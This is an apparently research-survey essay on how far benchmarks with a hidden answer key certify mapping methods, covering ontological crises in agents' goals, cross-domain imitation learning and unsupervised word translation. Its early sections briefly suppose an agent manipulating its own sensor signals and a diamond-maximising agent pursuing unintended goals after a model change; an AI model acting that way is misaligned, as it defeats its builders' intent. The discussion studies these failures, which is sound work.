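# What Benchmarks with a Hidden Known Correspondence Can Certify About Methods Later Used Without One

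## Carrying a goal into a new world model, and testing with a withheld answer

A correspondence, or mapping, is a rule that pairs the items of one description with the items of another, such as English words with French ones, or the states of an old physical theory with the states of its successor. Researchers in several fields have built methods that search for a mapping without being given any of the pairs. They test such a method on a problem whose answer they know but withhold from it, and count how much of the answer it recovers. They then use the method on problems where nobody knows the answer, and the earlier score is a large part of the reason to believe the results. The strength of that reason depends on what the two kinds of problem have in common. A puzzle about artificial agents shows the difficulty in its simplest form.

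### Goals and world models

A world model, or ontology, is the set of states and rules of change in which an agent describes its surroundings. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, trace the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and try out actions on them before acting. The team also acknowledge that the field has no consensus on what the term means. The core definition in *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) is that a world model predicts the next state from a given state and action.

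Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, adds the link to what the agent sees. Levine defines a world model as a probability distribution over which states produce which observations, together with a transition rule T(z′ | z, a), the probability of arriving in state z′ after taking action a in state z. Neither part is guaranteed to match the real world. A delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the customer's address still has a world model in this sense, and it will leave the package on the highway.

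A utility function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state (or, in Levine's version, to each whole history of states, observations and actions). The agent then picks the actions with the highest expected number. Because the function is defined in terms of one model's states, the agent can't apply it after adopting a better model with different states. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. One of de Blanc's examples is an agent that uses classical physics and whose goal is to keep some region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by how atoms move. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not fundamental, and perhaps do not appear at all, it will predict the world better but have no way to work out how desirable any state is.

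Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, gives the example of a household robot that collects spare change. A prankster replaces its everyday model of coins and carpets with modern particle physics. The program crashes because its utility function needs a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, and the new model doesn't supply one.

Crashing is one of the milder outcomes. LessWrong's tutorial *Ontology Identification* imagines programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, and who build an agent to make as much diamond as possible. They define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and they let the agent consider only universes made of classical atoms. The agent then observes nuclear phenomena. The simplest classical universe that fits the new data is probably one containing an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates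 nuclear physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent now tries to maximise diamond in the outer universe, which contains the computer. Its actions are hard to predict, but they would not be what the programmers wanted.

Defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs would avoid these problems, because those inputs remain defined when its model changes. De Blanc reasonably finds this unsatisfactory, since an agent's builders care about what happens in the world. Sensor signals are only a proxy for that, and the agent may learn to manipulate them.

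A mapping between the two models would resolve the crisis directly, so the whole problem becomes finding one. Let U be the utility function on the old model's states, and let φ map each state of the new model to a state of the old one. Then the utility of a new state s is U(φ(s)), the utility of the old state it corresponds to. For the diamond maker, φ would map a nucleus with six protons (and its electrons) to "carbon atom", and the old definition of diamond would work again.

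There may be no right φ to find. The tutorial's example is whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, should count as carbon when valuing diamonds. The question does not arise in atomic physics, and nuclear physics does not answer it. Wei Dai suspects that human values, which refer to a patchwork of evolved concepts, may have no principled translation at all.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state the problem generally, starting from the philosopher W. V. Quine's point that two models can make exactly the same predictions with entirely different internal structures. They then prove that one agent can be certain its concept is a function of whatever concepts another agent uses if the two agree in their predictions, each one's concepts explain all the dependence between separate parts of the observations, and the first agent's concept can be recovered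 from each part alone. Many sets of observations contain no such concept, but the temperature of a gas at equilibrium qualifies because it can be determined from any chunk of the gas and, once it is fixed, distant chunks are independent.

### Testing a method against a hidden answer

Researchers can't score a method for finding φ by applying it to an agent that has just replaced its physics, because if anyone knew the correct φ, the method would not be needed. A use of the method in which nobody knows the correct mapping is a *target use*. To get a score, researchers instead use a *withheld-answer benchmark*, a test whose designers know the correct mapping, keep it from the method, and use it to grade the result. The withheld mapping is the *answer key*.

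In *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019) ran a test of this kind on simulated bodies. Their method learns a mapping between the states of two bodies from recordings of both performing the same tasks, without information about which moments in the recordings match. For some pairs, such as two pendulums, the true mapping was a known renaming of states, so they could measure the average distance between it and the learned mapping. On the pendulums, that distance was 0.057, compared with 0.72 for the best rival method.

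Kim and colleagues also matched a simulated snake of four links with one of three. Those two worlds may have no exact mapping between them, so there was no answer key to grade against. The researchers inspected the matched movements instead, and found that the joints lined up sensibly and the rhythm of the wiggle was preserved. That may be enough for this case, but it is a different kind of evidence from the 0.057 figure, which the same paper reports for the same method.

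Without a key, a researcher can still compute a *key-free score*, a measure of a mapping's quality that needs only the two models or the data. The obvious one is agreement in prediction. The researcher translates a state through the mapping, has the other model predict what happens next, and checks whether the prediction matches. Many methods search for a mapping by improving a score of this sort, but an excellent score does not show that the mapping is correct, as a very small example demonstrates.

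### Three rooms

An agent's old model has three rooms in a line, A, B and C, with a reward for being in A. The agent has two commands. "Stay" leaves it where it is. "Move" takes it from A or C to B, and from B to A or C with probability one half each. The new model has states 1, 2 and 3, also in a line, and the same two commands work the same way. The names carry no information, and neither model records what a room looks like. The agent has to work out which state in the new model has the reward.

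Three states can be paired with three rooms in six ways, and each pairing is tested by whether it preserves the transitions. *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives the exact condition for a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A one-to-one renaming counts as a relabelling if it leaves every probability unchanged. The new model has no rewards yet, so only the transitions matter here. A pairing can be scored without the key by adding up the absolute differences between each "move" probability in the new model and its counterpart in the old, where zero is a perfect score.

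Four of the pairings put B at an end of the line and score 4.0. The other two score zero. One sends 1 to A and 3 to C, which places the reward on state 1. Its mirror image sends 1 to C and 3 to A, which places the reward on state 3. If state 1 really is room A, an agent using the mirror-image mapping will walk to state 3 and stay there permanently, as far from the reward as it can get, even though that mapping has a perfect key-free score.

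The cause is a *symmetry*, a relabelling of states that leaves everything the method can observe unchanged. Swapping the names 1 and 3, for example, leaves the new model exactly as it was. Definitions differ on whether a symmetry must also preserve rewards. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol et al., 2020) requires it to preserve both rewards and transitions, as when one reflects a pole balancing on a cart from left to right. *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) considers only transitions. The second definition is the relevant one for an agent in an ontological crisis. The reward distinguishes A from C in the old model, but the new model has no reward to compare it with, because the agent's task is to place the reward there.

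More data will not break the tie, which also arises outside toy examples. *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Fickinger et al., 2021) lists as a limitation that its method recovers the best behaviour only up to isometries, transformations such as reflections that keep all distances the same. The paper reports that, in practice, running the method from several random starting points lets one find a best behaviour for the new body. But recognising which run found it requires knowing the true task in the new world, as researchers do in a benchmark.

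In a slight variation of the example, the door of room A sticks, so one "move" in ten from A fails, and one in ten from state 1 fails too.

| Mapping | Reward lands on | Mismatch, plain rooms | Mismatch, sticking door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→A, 2→B, 3→C | state 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1→C, 2→B, 3→A | state 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The other four | state 1, 2 or 3 | 4.0 | 3.8 to 4.0 |

Only one mapping fits perfectly, and it is the correct one. The problem is now *identifiable*, meaning that only one answer fits the available data under the stated assumptions. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) formally defines a model as identifiable if no two different settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of data.

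They illustrate this with a coin. If θ is the chance of heads, we can learn θ from enough tosses. Suppose instead that a computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ and prints "heads" when the number is positive. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4 both give heads about 69% of the time, so no number of tosses can distinguish them.

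Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model, not of the estimation method, so a better algorithm cannot make up for its absence. Even when a model is identifiable, too little data can give the wrong answer. If the door sticks one time in ten, fifty attempts to leave state 1 will almost always include a failure (the chance of none is about 0.5%). If it sticks one time in a hundred, the chance of seeing no failure in fifty attempts is about 61%, and in that case the rooms will look symmetric although they are not.

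A leftover ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that researchers who separate mixed signals can recover each one only up to its scale, and few of them consider this a problem. In the three rooms, the ambiguity is a single reflection, and it determines whether the agent reaches its goal or the opposite of that goal.

The sticking door breaks the tie only because both models include it. If the old model left it out and only the new, more accurate one had it, both line-preserving mappings would score 0.2, and the agent would face the same tie as before. This is likely to happen when an agent improves its physics, because a better model typically contains details that its predecessor lacked.

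In the plain rooms, even the best possible method can only guess between two perfect mappings, so it will match the answer key half the time and look mediocre in a table of results. A benchmark designer can accept either mapping as correct or choose a world in which only one fits. A designer who wants a clean test will tend to use the sticking door, or something that does the same job, such as sensors that distinguish the two ends of a corridor (de Blanc's own test of a method for finding φ has these). This isn't dishonest, since a test that no method can pass can't show which method is better. But the designer has added the feature that makes the problem solvable, and nobody adds such a feature to the setting where the method is later used.

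### Three claims a score might support

A good benchmark score can serve as evidence for three claims of very different strength:

- **It can work.** The method found the correct mapping at least once, without the answer key.
- **It usually works on problems of this family.** A *benchmark family* is the class of test problems that one recipe produces, such as a program that generates corridors of random length with one sticking door.
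- **It worked in this target use.** The mapping that the method has just produced, where nobody holds a key, is correct.

Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, draws nearly the same distinctions for randomised trials in development economics: "it works somewhere", "it works in general" and "it will work for us". Trials are good at establishing the first. Cartwright's cautionary example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Malnutrition fell there, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes. Bangladesh copied the programme, but after six years malnutrition was as common in the areas that had it as in those that didn't.

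The Bangladeshi planners could measure the children and so find out that the programme had failed. But in a target use, users may never discover that a mapping is wrong, because their only available check is a key-free score, and a wrong mapping can score perfectly, as the three rooms show.

If a method finds the correct mapping in 950 of 1,000 random corridors with sticking doors, that is excellent evidence that it can work and good evidence that it usually works on corridors from that generator. Statistical bounds can make the second claim precise. But if someone then runs the method on a corridor of unknown origin, and that corridor has no sticking door, the chance of a correct answer is at best one half, regardless of the test results. Levine describes a similar gap in a hypothetical program for proving inequalities. The program passes its held-out test because the test problems reuse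 the standard forms and substitutions in the training problems, but the mathematician who then uses it needs a different kind of lemma.

We can infer that a method worked on the target from its usual success on this family only if we have a reason to think the target resembles the family in the ways that made the family solvable. Benchmark scores do not supply that reason. For each method from here on, we will ask whether anything else does, and how far it can take us from knowing that the method can work to knowing that it worked on the target.

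## Goals moved between small simulated worlds

In a tiny experiment on the ontological crisis, De Blanc wrote two models of a corridor, had a program search for a mapping between them, and checked where the agent's goal ended up. Robotics researchers have since run much larger tests of a related problem, in which a learner transfers a skill from one simulated body to another. They often know which states of the two bodies match, so they could grade the mapping, but they usually grade the skill instead.

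### De Blanc's corridor

Both models in de Blanc's method have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent issues a command, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. In a model with n states, each command x has an n × n matrix Tˣ whose columns give the probabilities of the next state. A single matrix A has columns that give the probabilities of each sensor reading. The two models must have the same commands and possible readings.

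The mapping φ sends each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, so it is a matrix too. De Blanc adds a second matrix running the other way, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. With a good pair, either model can approximate the other. To predict what command x does in the new model, one translates the current state into the old model with φ, applies the old model's Tˣ, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the sensor readings should also agree.

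De Blanc measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), a standard measure of how badly a distribution Q approximates a distribution P, which is zero only when the two are identical. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the program looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where D adds up the divergences column by column. (The paper's printed formula has an extra matrix in each sensor term, which makes the sizes mismatch. The version above follows its verbal description.) No answer key enters the sum, so this is a key-free score. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it, weighted by their probabilities.

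In the example, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. Its commands are "left" and "right", and its sensor distinguishes the left end, the right end and everything in between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc looked for a mapping between the two corridors by hill climbing, which repeatedly makes small changes that improve the score. He ran the search ten times from random starting points, got several different solutions and kept the best. That mapping matches each end with the same end of the other corridor and splits the new middle square almost evenly (0.503 to 0.496) between the two old inner squares. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else.

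This agrees with de Blanc's intuition, which was the only standard for judging the answer. He allows that perhaps, at a stretch, the agent should stand one square short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it expected.

The paper does not discuss what happens when two maps fit equally well. Its corridor can't produce a tie between the correct map and its mirror image, because "left" and "right" mean the same thing in both models and the sensor distinguishes the two ends. Either feature alone would prevent the tie. Suppose instead that two four-square corridors have a single command, "move", which takes the agent to a random neighbouring square, and a sensor that reports only whether the agent is at an end. Then the correct map and its mirror image tie at zero, as in the three rooms, and the random starting point of the search determines which end gets the utility.

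Averaging the two maps would assign a utility of one half to each end, which would reflect the agent's ignorance. But the averaged map scores 8 ln 2, or about 5.5, because translating there and back loses the information about which half of the corridor the agent is in. The criterion therefore ranks an arbitrary choice of one map above the average. It also can't meet de Blanc's requirements here. He wants the structure of the models alone to determine φ, and φ to be an exact match whenever the models are exact copies, but a symmetrical world has two exact matches and its structure gives no basis for choosing between them.

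De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is defined only for one class of models and is computationally intractable for large models. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when the states are continuous. Commenters in a forum thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, added that the paper doesn't motivate its choice of divergence, and that looking for specific algorithms may be premature while the philosophical problems are unsolved.

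### Carrying a skill to another body

In imitation learning, a learner picks up a task from recordings of an expert. In the cross-domain version, the expert has a different body or viewpoint, so the learner needs a mapping between the two domains. Kim and colleagues hid which states matched but sorted the recordings by task, so the learner was given the correspondence between tasks and had to find only the one between states.

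Their method learns a map f from the learner's states to the expert's and a map g from the expert's actions to the learner's. To act, the learner translates its state with f, looks up what the expert would do there, and translates that action back with g. Training pushes the two maps to reproduce the recorded behaviour in the learner's world and to produce translated transitions that a second network can't distinguish from the expert's real ones.

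Kim and colleagues prove a theorem for finite worlds without randomness. Roughly, a *reduction* is a map that preserves the dynamics along the best behaviour and treats an action as optimal only if it is. If f and g meet both training aims perfectly, and g never merges two expert actions, then f belongs to a reduction. The theorem therefore guarantees usefulness for the tasks in question, but there may be several reductions, and it does not guarantee that the method will find the one in the answer key.

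The researchers measured the error of the map itself on three pairs of worlds, including the two pendulums. For an arm seen from two viewpoints, the average error was 0.092, compared with 5.12 for the best competing method. For a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, it was 0.178, compared with 1.62. These last two figures count only the pole's angle and angular velocity, because the cart's motion has no counterpart in the pendulum.

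Six further problems were scored on task performance. After training to reach some goals, the arm had to reach new goals placed as far away as possible, push a block, or trace letters. Reward is more informative on these new tasks than on the old ones. However, the important detail for goal transfer, given in an appendix, is that the arm's state includes the goal's coordinates but the learned map acts only on the other coordinates. In the letter-tracing problem, one view is rotated by 180 degrees, so a joint at (1, 1) appears at (−1, −1). The method has to discover this rotation for the joints but not for the goal.

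*Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* asks for much less data. Its learner gets one recording of the expert and a measure of distance in each world, and can practise in its own. It uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of points through the distances inside each set. It looks for weights u(x, y), saying how strongly expert point x matches learner point y, that minimise

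Σ |d_E(x, x′) − d_A(y, y′)|² u(x, y) u(x′, y′),

where d_E and d_A are the distances in the expert's and the learner's worlds. Two points that are far apart in one world should match points that are far apart in the other. The learner's training reward is high when this sum is small.

The paper's theorem assumes that some distance-preserving map, or isometry, carries the expert's rewards, dynamics and starting states exactly onto the learner's. Under that assumption, the behaviour that minimises the distance is an isometric copy of an optimal one, but may not be optimal itself. The first test, a maze and its mirror image, satisfies the assumption by construction. Every isometric copy of the best route through that maze is also a best route, so the ambiguity does not affect the result, and the method found a best route. It also transferred the swing-up task from a pendulum to a pole on a cart,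 which has a different number of state dimensions.

The ambiguity causes failures in the last test, where a two-legged walker imitates a running cheetah. The walker runs forward, which is correct, or backward, depending on the random seed. The training reward converged quickly and consistently across five seeds in all three tests, so a user could not have detected the failures by watching it. *BIFROST* (2026), a paper on moving from simulators to real robots, points out that the method also needs well-defined distances on low-dimensional states in both worlds.

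Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency*, rely on agreement in prediction, as de Blanc does, but with neural networks. From separate recordings in worlds X and Y, their method learns a map G from observations in X to states in Y, a map H for actions, and a model F that predicts the next state in Y. It then requires

G(xₜ₊₁) ≈ F(G(xₜ), H(xₜ, aₜ)).

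Translating and then predicting should give the same result as letting the step happen and then translating. Checking only that translating there and back returns the original moment is not enough, because G could send each moment to the wrong one and its inverse could undo the error. If F and G were trained together, they could also pass the prediction test by sending everything to zero, so the researchers train F first and then freeze it.

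For the tests with an answer key, X was camera images of a simulated body and Y was the same body's internal state. The researchers used the simulator's true states only for grading. On a cheetah-like runner, the method's average error was 0.57, compared with 2.07 for CycleGAN, which translates from one domain to the other and back without using dynamics, and 2.18 for a random map. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained on internal states and run on images through the map earned 1,504 points, while one trained directly in the image world earned 3,689. On a physical robot arm, the method's average error in locating the arm's tip from video of random movements was 0.025, compared with 0.18 for CycleGAN.

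Two choices made the image tests easier. Both worlds contained the same body, so the researchers fixed the action map at the correct answer. They also reported no results for two of their five bodies, the walker and the hopper, because even training on correctly paired images and states worked poorly for those two. I think that's a reasonable use of a researcher's time, but it means the scores cover only worlds where the researchers already had reason to think the answer was learnable.

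In another test, Zhang and colleagues moved a policy from a two-legged cheetah to a three-legged one. It earned 2,471 points, compared with 6,270 in its original body. The action map had to be learned, but it started with the identity on the shared joints and copied the nearest leg's actions for the new leg. A starting point can put the search closer to the right map than to a mirrored one even if it is a poor policy. So the fact that this one does much worse on its own doesn't fully support their claim that it establishes no correspondence.

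This success may not carry over to other worlds. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics*, later ran an enhanced version of Zhang and colleagues' method on five tasks of their own and found that it generally performed poorly and could be unstable. They attribute this to the method ignoring rewards in the new world. Results for a rival method deserve somewhat less weight, because researchers usually tune their own more carefully.

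### Full reward with the wrong map

A translated policy can earn full reward even when the mapping behind it is wrong about most states. Suppose an agent lives on a three-by-three grid, with commands for up, down, left and right, and its new model describes the same grid under new names. The learned mapping swaps the left and right columns, and swaps the commands "left" and "right" to match. The test task is to reach the middle square of the top row. The translated policy gets there from every starting square in the fewest steps, so it earns full reward. The mapping also predicts every transition correctly, but it is wrong about six of the nine squares. If the task is instead to reach the top-left corner, the agent will walk to the top-right corner.

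Using the corner as a second training task would expose the error. Kim and colleagues observe that more shared tasks are likely to leave fewer maps that fit them all, and here only one of the eight rotations and reflections of the grid fits both tasks. But someone would first have to demonstrate reaching the top-left corner in the new world, which requires already knowing where the goal is.

Chen and colleagues' method learns two maps, φ for states and ψ for actions, from rewards observed in the new world. It uses Q, the old world's estimate of the total future reward for taking an action in a state. For each observed step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, the method adjusts these maps to bring Q(φ(s), ψ(a)) closer to r + γQ(φ(s′), ψ(a′)), where γ discounts later rewards and a′ is the next action. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the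 best one. The bound depends on how closely these two quantities match and on the errors of a second estimate, which the method learns from scratch in the new world. It does not depend on whether φ matches the right states.

In one test, the old world contained a simulated four-legged "ant" trained to run forward, and the new world contained the same ant with a reward for running backward. Since the bodies are identical, the correct state map is the identity. The old knowledge was harmful when the map was fixed at the identity, but useful when the method learned a map, which could exploit the ant's front–back symmetry. The learned map is right for earning the new reward but wrong for preserving what "forward" meant in the old model.

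The two kinds of score can also diverge when the researchers supply correct pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained one map only on paired images and states, and another on the same pairs plus a requirement that predictions agree. The second map had a slightly larger error but earned more reward, probably because a running policy reaches states missing from the training data.

What researchers score depends largely on how they made the pair of worlds:

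| Test by | Pair of worlds | Exact map guaranteed? | What they scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Two pendulums | Yes, a known renaming | The map |
| Kim and colleagues | Pendulum and pole on a cart | Only for the pole's motion | The map, for the pole only |
| Kim and colleagues | One arm, two viewpoints | Yes, one view transforms into the other | The map, and new tasks |
| Kim and colleagues | Two-link and three-link arms | No | New tasks |
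| *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* | Maze and mirror image | Yes, a reflection | Behaviour |
| *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* | Cheetah and walker | No | Behaviour |
| Zhang and colleagues | Images and states of one body | Yes, one simulator produces both | The map, and reward |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two-legged and three-legged cheetahs | No | Reward |
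| Chen and colleagues | One ant, opposite goals | Yes, the identity | Reward |

Almost all the map scores in the table come from pairs that describe the same body twice. The exception is the pendulum and the pole on a cart, where the researchers could grade only the motion that the two bodies share. Nobody could guarantee an exact map for the other pairs of different bodies, so the researchers sensibly scored behaviour or reward instead. But an agent that moves from classical to quantum physics is closer to those pairs, which have no map scores. It can't use reward instead, because its new model doesn't have one yet.

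Recent work mostly deals with the ambiguity by giving the method part of the answer. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (Chu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that there may be infinitely many ways to match two worlds exactly, and adds a few expert recordings from the new world, sometimes only one. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a variant of transport that uses some known pairs as anchors. *BIFROST* trains on paired data. *UniLatent* (2026), which transfers skills between robot arms, uses a simulator to draw different robots with their grippers in the same pose, which produces matching images automatically. These are good ways to get robots working, but the results are less relevant to a setting where nobody can supply a pair.

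De Blanc's experiment with one corridor appears to be the only one that translates a utility function between two models and checks which states in the new model receive the utility. A larger test would not be hard to build. A designer could generate many pairs of small models, some with symmetries and some without, define a goal in the old model of each pair, and hide the list of new states that ought to satisfy it. The score would be how often U(φ(s)) picks out those states.

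## Translating words without a dictionary

Between 2017 and 2020, machine translation researchers ran withheld-answer benchmarks on a far larger scale than de Blanc's one corridor. Their methods matched words instead of states, and the researchers checked the matches against a bilingual dictionary. The methods were meant for languages that have no such dictionary. Because many languages do have one, other researchers could test a successful method on new language pairs to see how widely it worked.

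In *unsupervised bilingual dictionary induction*, a program receives a large body of text in each of two languages, with no translations between them, and has to produce a list of word pairs. This is possible because words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. A *word embedding* is a vector, usually of 300 numbers, that a program learns for each word from the words around it. Words used in similar ways get nearby vectors, so each language becomes a cloud of points in a 300-dimensional space. By 2013 researchers had noticed that these clouds have similar shapes in different languages, and had used 5,000 known word pairs to learn a map from one cloud to another.

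### Rotating one cloud onto another

*Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) does not use the known pairs. Its map is a 300 × 300 matrix W that multiplies each source-language vector, and the method finds W in two steps.

The first step is adversarial. A neural network called the discriminator learns to distinguish mapped source vectors Wx from target vectors y, while training adjusts W to make the discriminator fail. When it does fail, the two clouds of vectors roughly overlap. The method also keeps W close to an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect the source cloud but leaves all distances within it unchanged.

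The second step refines the map. Among the most frequent words, the method keeps the pairs in which each word is the other's nearest neighbour, and treats them as a provisional dictionary. If the columns of X and Y hold the vectors of these pairs, the *orthogonal Procrustes problem* is to find the orthogonal W that minimises ‖WX − Y‖, the overall distance between partners. It has an exact solution, W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ. (Researchers have since used the same calculation to align embeddings of sentences and images.)

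To translate a word, one maps its vector and looks for the nearest target word. In spaces of many dimensions, however, some words are "hubs" that lie close to a great many others and turn up as the translation of everything. Conneau and colleagues therefore rank candidates by

2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and r is a vector's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. A hub has a high r, so it drops down the ranking.

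They also needed a score that doesn't use the key, to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. They translate the 10,000 most frequent source words and average the similarity between each mapped word and its translation. In the training run they plot, this score follows the true accuracy closely.

The researchers used the dictionary only for grading. The usual measure is *precision at 1*, the percentage of test words (1,500 here) whose top-ranked translation appears in the dictionary. From English to Spanish, the method scored 81.7, against 81.4 for a supervised map learned from 5,000 known pairs. It also matched the supervised map on German, but fell behind on Russian (44.0 against 51.7) and Chinese (32.5 against 42.7). The researchers chose Esperanto to represent languages with few translated texts. Their method scored 28.2 on it, against 29.3 for the supervised map, and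 they concluded that it works for low-resource languages. Esperanto is an odd choice to represent them because it is a constructed language with a largely European vocabulary and a very regular grammar.

### Other languages, other texts

These results show that the method can work, but whether it usually works depends on the languages tested. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, noticed that none of the languages paired with English in the original test (Spanish, French, German, Russian and Chinese) is agglutinative. An agglutinative language builds words by stringing endings together. In Finnish, for example, "in the house" is *talossa* and "from the house" is *talosta*, so one English noun corresponds to many Finnish forms. Søgaard and colleagues added four agglutinative languages (Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish),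 along with Greek and Polish, which are not agglutinative.

| Pair | Precision at 1, no dictionary | Precision at 1, starting from identical words | Spectral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.89 | 82.62 | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.83 | 52.63 | 2.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.71 | 39.22 | 3.14 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.06 | 46.56 | 3.27 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.62 | 24.35 | 3.98 |
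| English–Greek | 0.07 | 42.96 | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.00 | 31.45 | 6.61 |
| English–Finnish | 0.09 | 28.01 | 7.33 |

The third column comes from a simple alternative that uses words spelled the same in both languages as the provisional dictionary and goes straight to the Procrustes step. Its results show that a usable map from English to Finnish exists, but the adversarial step doesn't find it.

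Agglutination can't be the whole explanation, because the method did reasonably well on Hungarian and Turkish but not on Greek. Søgaard and colleagues suspect that the way a language marks grammatical relations also matters, which is hard to check with eight pairs. How similar the two languages are seems to matter more than how complex either one is, since the method can match Estonian with Finnish. Lack of text doesn't explain the poor results either. The Finnish Wikipedia provided only 12 million words, against 363 million for Spanish, but the method scored 0.0 when the researchers repeated the Finnish run with a web corpus of 1.7 billion words.

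They then went back to English and Spanish and varied the source of the text, using parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents cut to the same size. The method worked when the text in both languages came from the same kind of source, and scored close to zero when it didn't. Next they changed the algorithm that produces the word vectors. Skip-gram learns by predicting the surrounding words from a word, and cbow by predicting a word from the words around it. With skip-gram for English and cbow for Spanish, precision fell from 81.89 to 0.00, although the new Spanish vectors did about as well as the old ones on tests within Spanish.

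Conneau and colleagues had seen a milder version of the same thing. Their English–Italian score was 45.1 on general web text and 66.2 on Wikipedia, and they attributed most of the gain to the change of text. Wikipedias in different languages cover many of the same subjects, and Søgaard and colleagues call them a near-parallel corpus. The original benchmark was therefore solvable because it combined fairly similar languages, matching texts and a single embedding algorithm. Researchers need not have chosen these features for that purpose, because languages with good vectors and good dictionaries are convenient to test. This is a *selection effect*, a difference between tested and untested problems caused by how researchers picked the tested ones. In *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning*, Doval, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2019) likewise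 complain that evaluation had concentrated on one controlled scenario.

According to a footnote in Søgaard and colleagues' paper, about one run in ten does succeed on Estonian, Finnish and Greek when the random seed is varied, and reaches roughly the level of Turkish. At that rate, thirty runs would include at least one success about 96% of the time, and the user would only have to recognise it. In the three rooms, recognising the right mapping was impossible because it tied with the wrong ones. Clouds of words are much more irregular than a row of rooms, so a wrong rotation ought to fit worse, and the key-free score might well pick out the good run. Søgaard and colleagues don't report whether it does. If every run has failed, one will still have the highest score, so picking the best run doesn't help.

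### Predicting failure from the shape of the clouds

Søgaard and colleagues propose a way to judge in advance whether a new pair resembles the ones that worked. Their measure, the *spectral difference*, is in the last column of the table.

They draw a graph for each language by connecting every word to its nearest neighbours. Let A be the graph's adjacency matrix, which records who is connected to whom, and D the diagonal matrix that holds each word's number of connections. The matrix L = D − A is the graph's Laplacian. Its eigenvalues λ summarise the overall shape of the graph and don't depend on the order or names of the words, so they are comparable across languages. The measure is

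Δ = Σᵢ (λ₁ᵢ − λ₂ᵢ)²,

summed over the k largest eigenvalues of each graph. For each graph they find the smallest k that covers 90% of the eigenvalue total, and they use the smaller of the two. A Δ of zero means that the spectra agree.

Across the eight pairs, precision falls as Δ rises, with a correlation of −0.89. The method worked on every pair with a Δ below 4 and failed on every pair with a Δ above 5. But Δ can't be calculated for an unknown pair of languages, because it requires a dictionary. The researchers computed it on ten small graphs of ten words each, and compared each one with the graph of the same words' translations, which they took from the test dictionaries.

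The formula doesn't require knowing which words match, so one can apply it to the most frequent words of each language. Dubossarsky, Vulić and colleagues (2020) did this in *The Secret is in the Spectra* for hundreds of language pairs, using 10,000 words per language. The measure's correlation with the scores of a dictionary-free method was only 0.34 to 0.49, depending on the collection of test dictionaries, so it accounts for at most a quarter of the variation. Dubossarsky and colleagues point out that the earlier figure was based on eight pairs. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the alignment method had also changed, and that seems to matter. In *Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low-Resource Languages using Graph Matching via Optimal Transport* (2022), the measure correlates only weakly with the scores of Procrustes alignment from English (0.28 in absolute value) but strongly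 with those of a graph-matching method (0.75).

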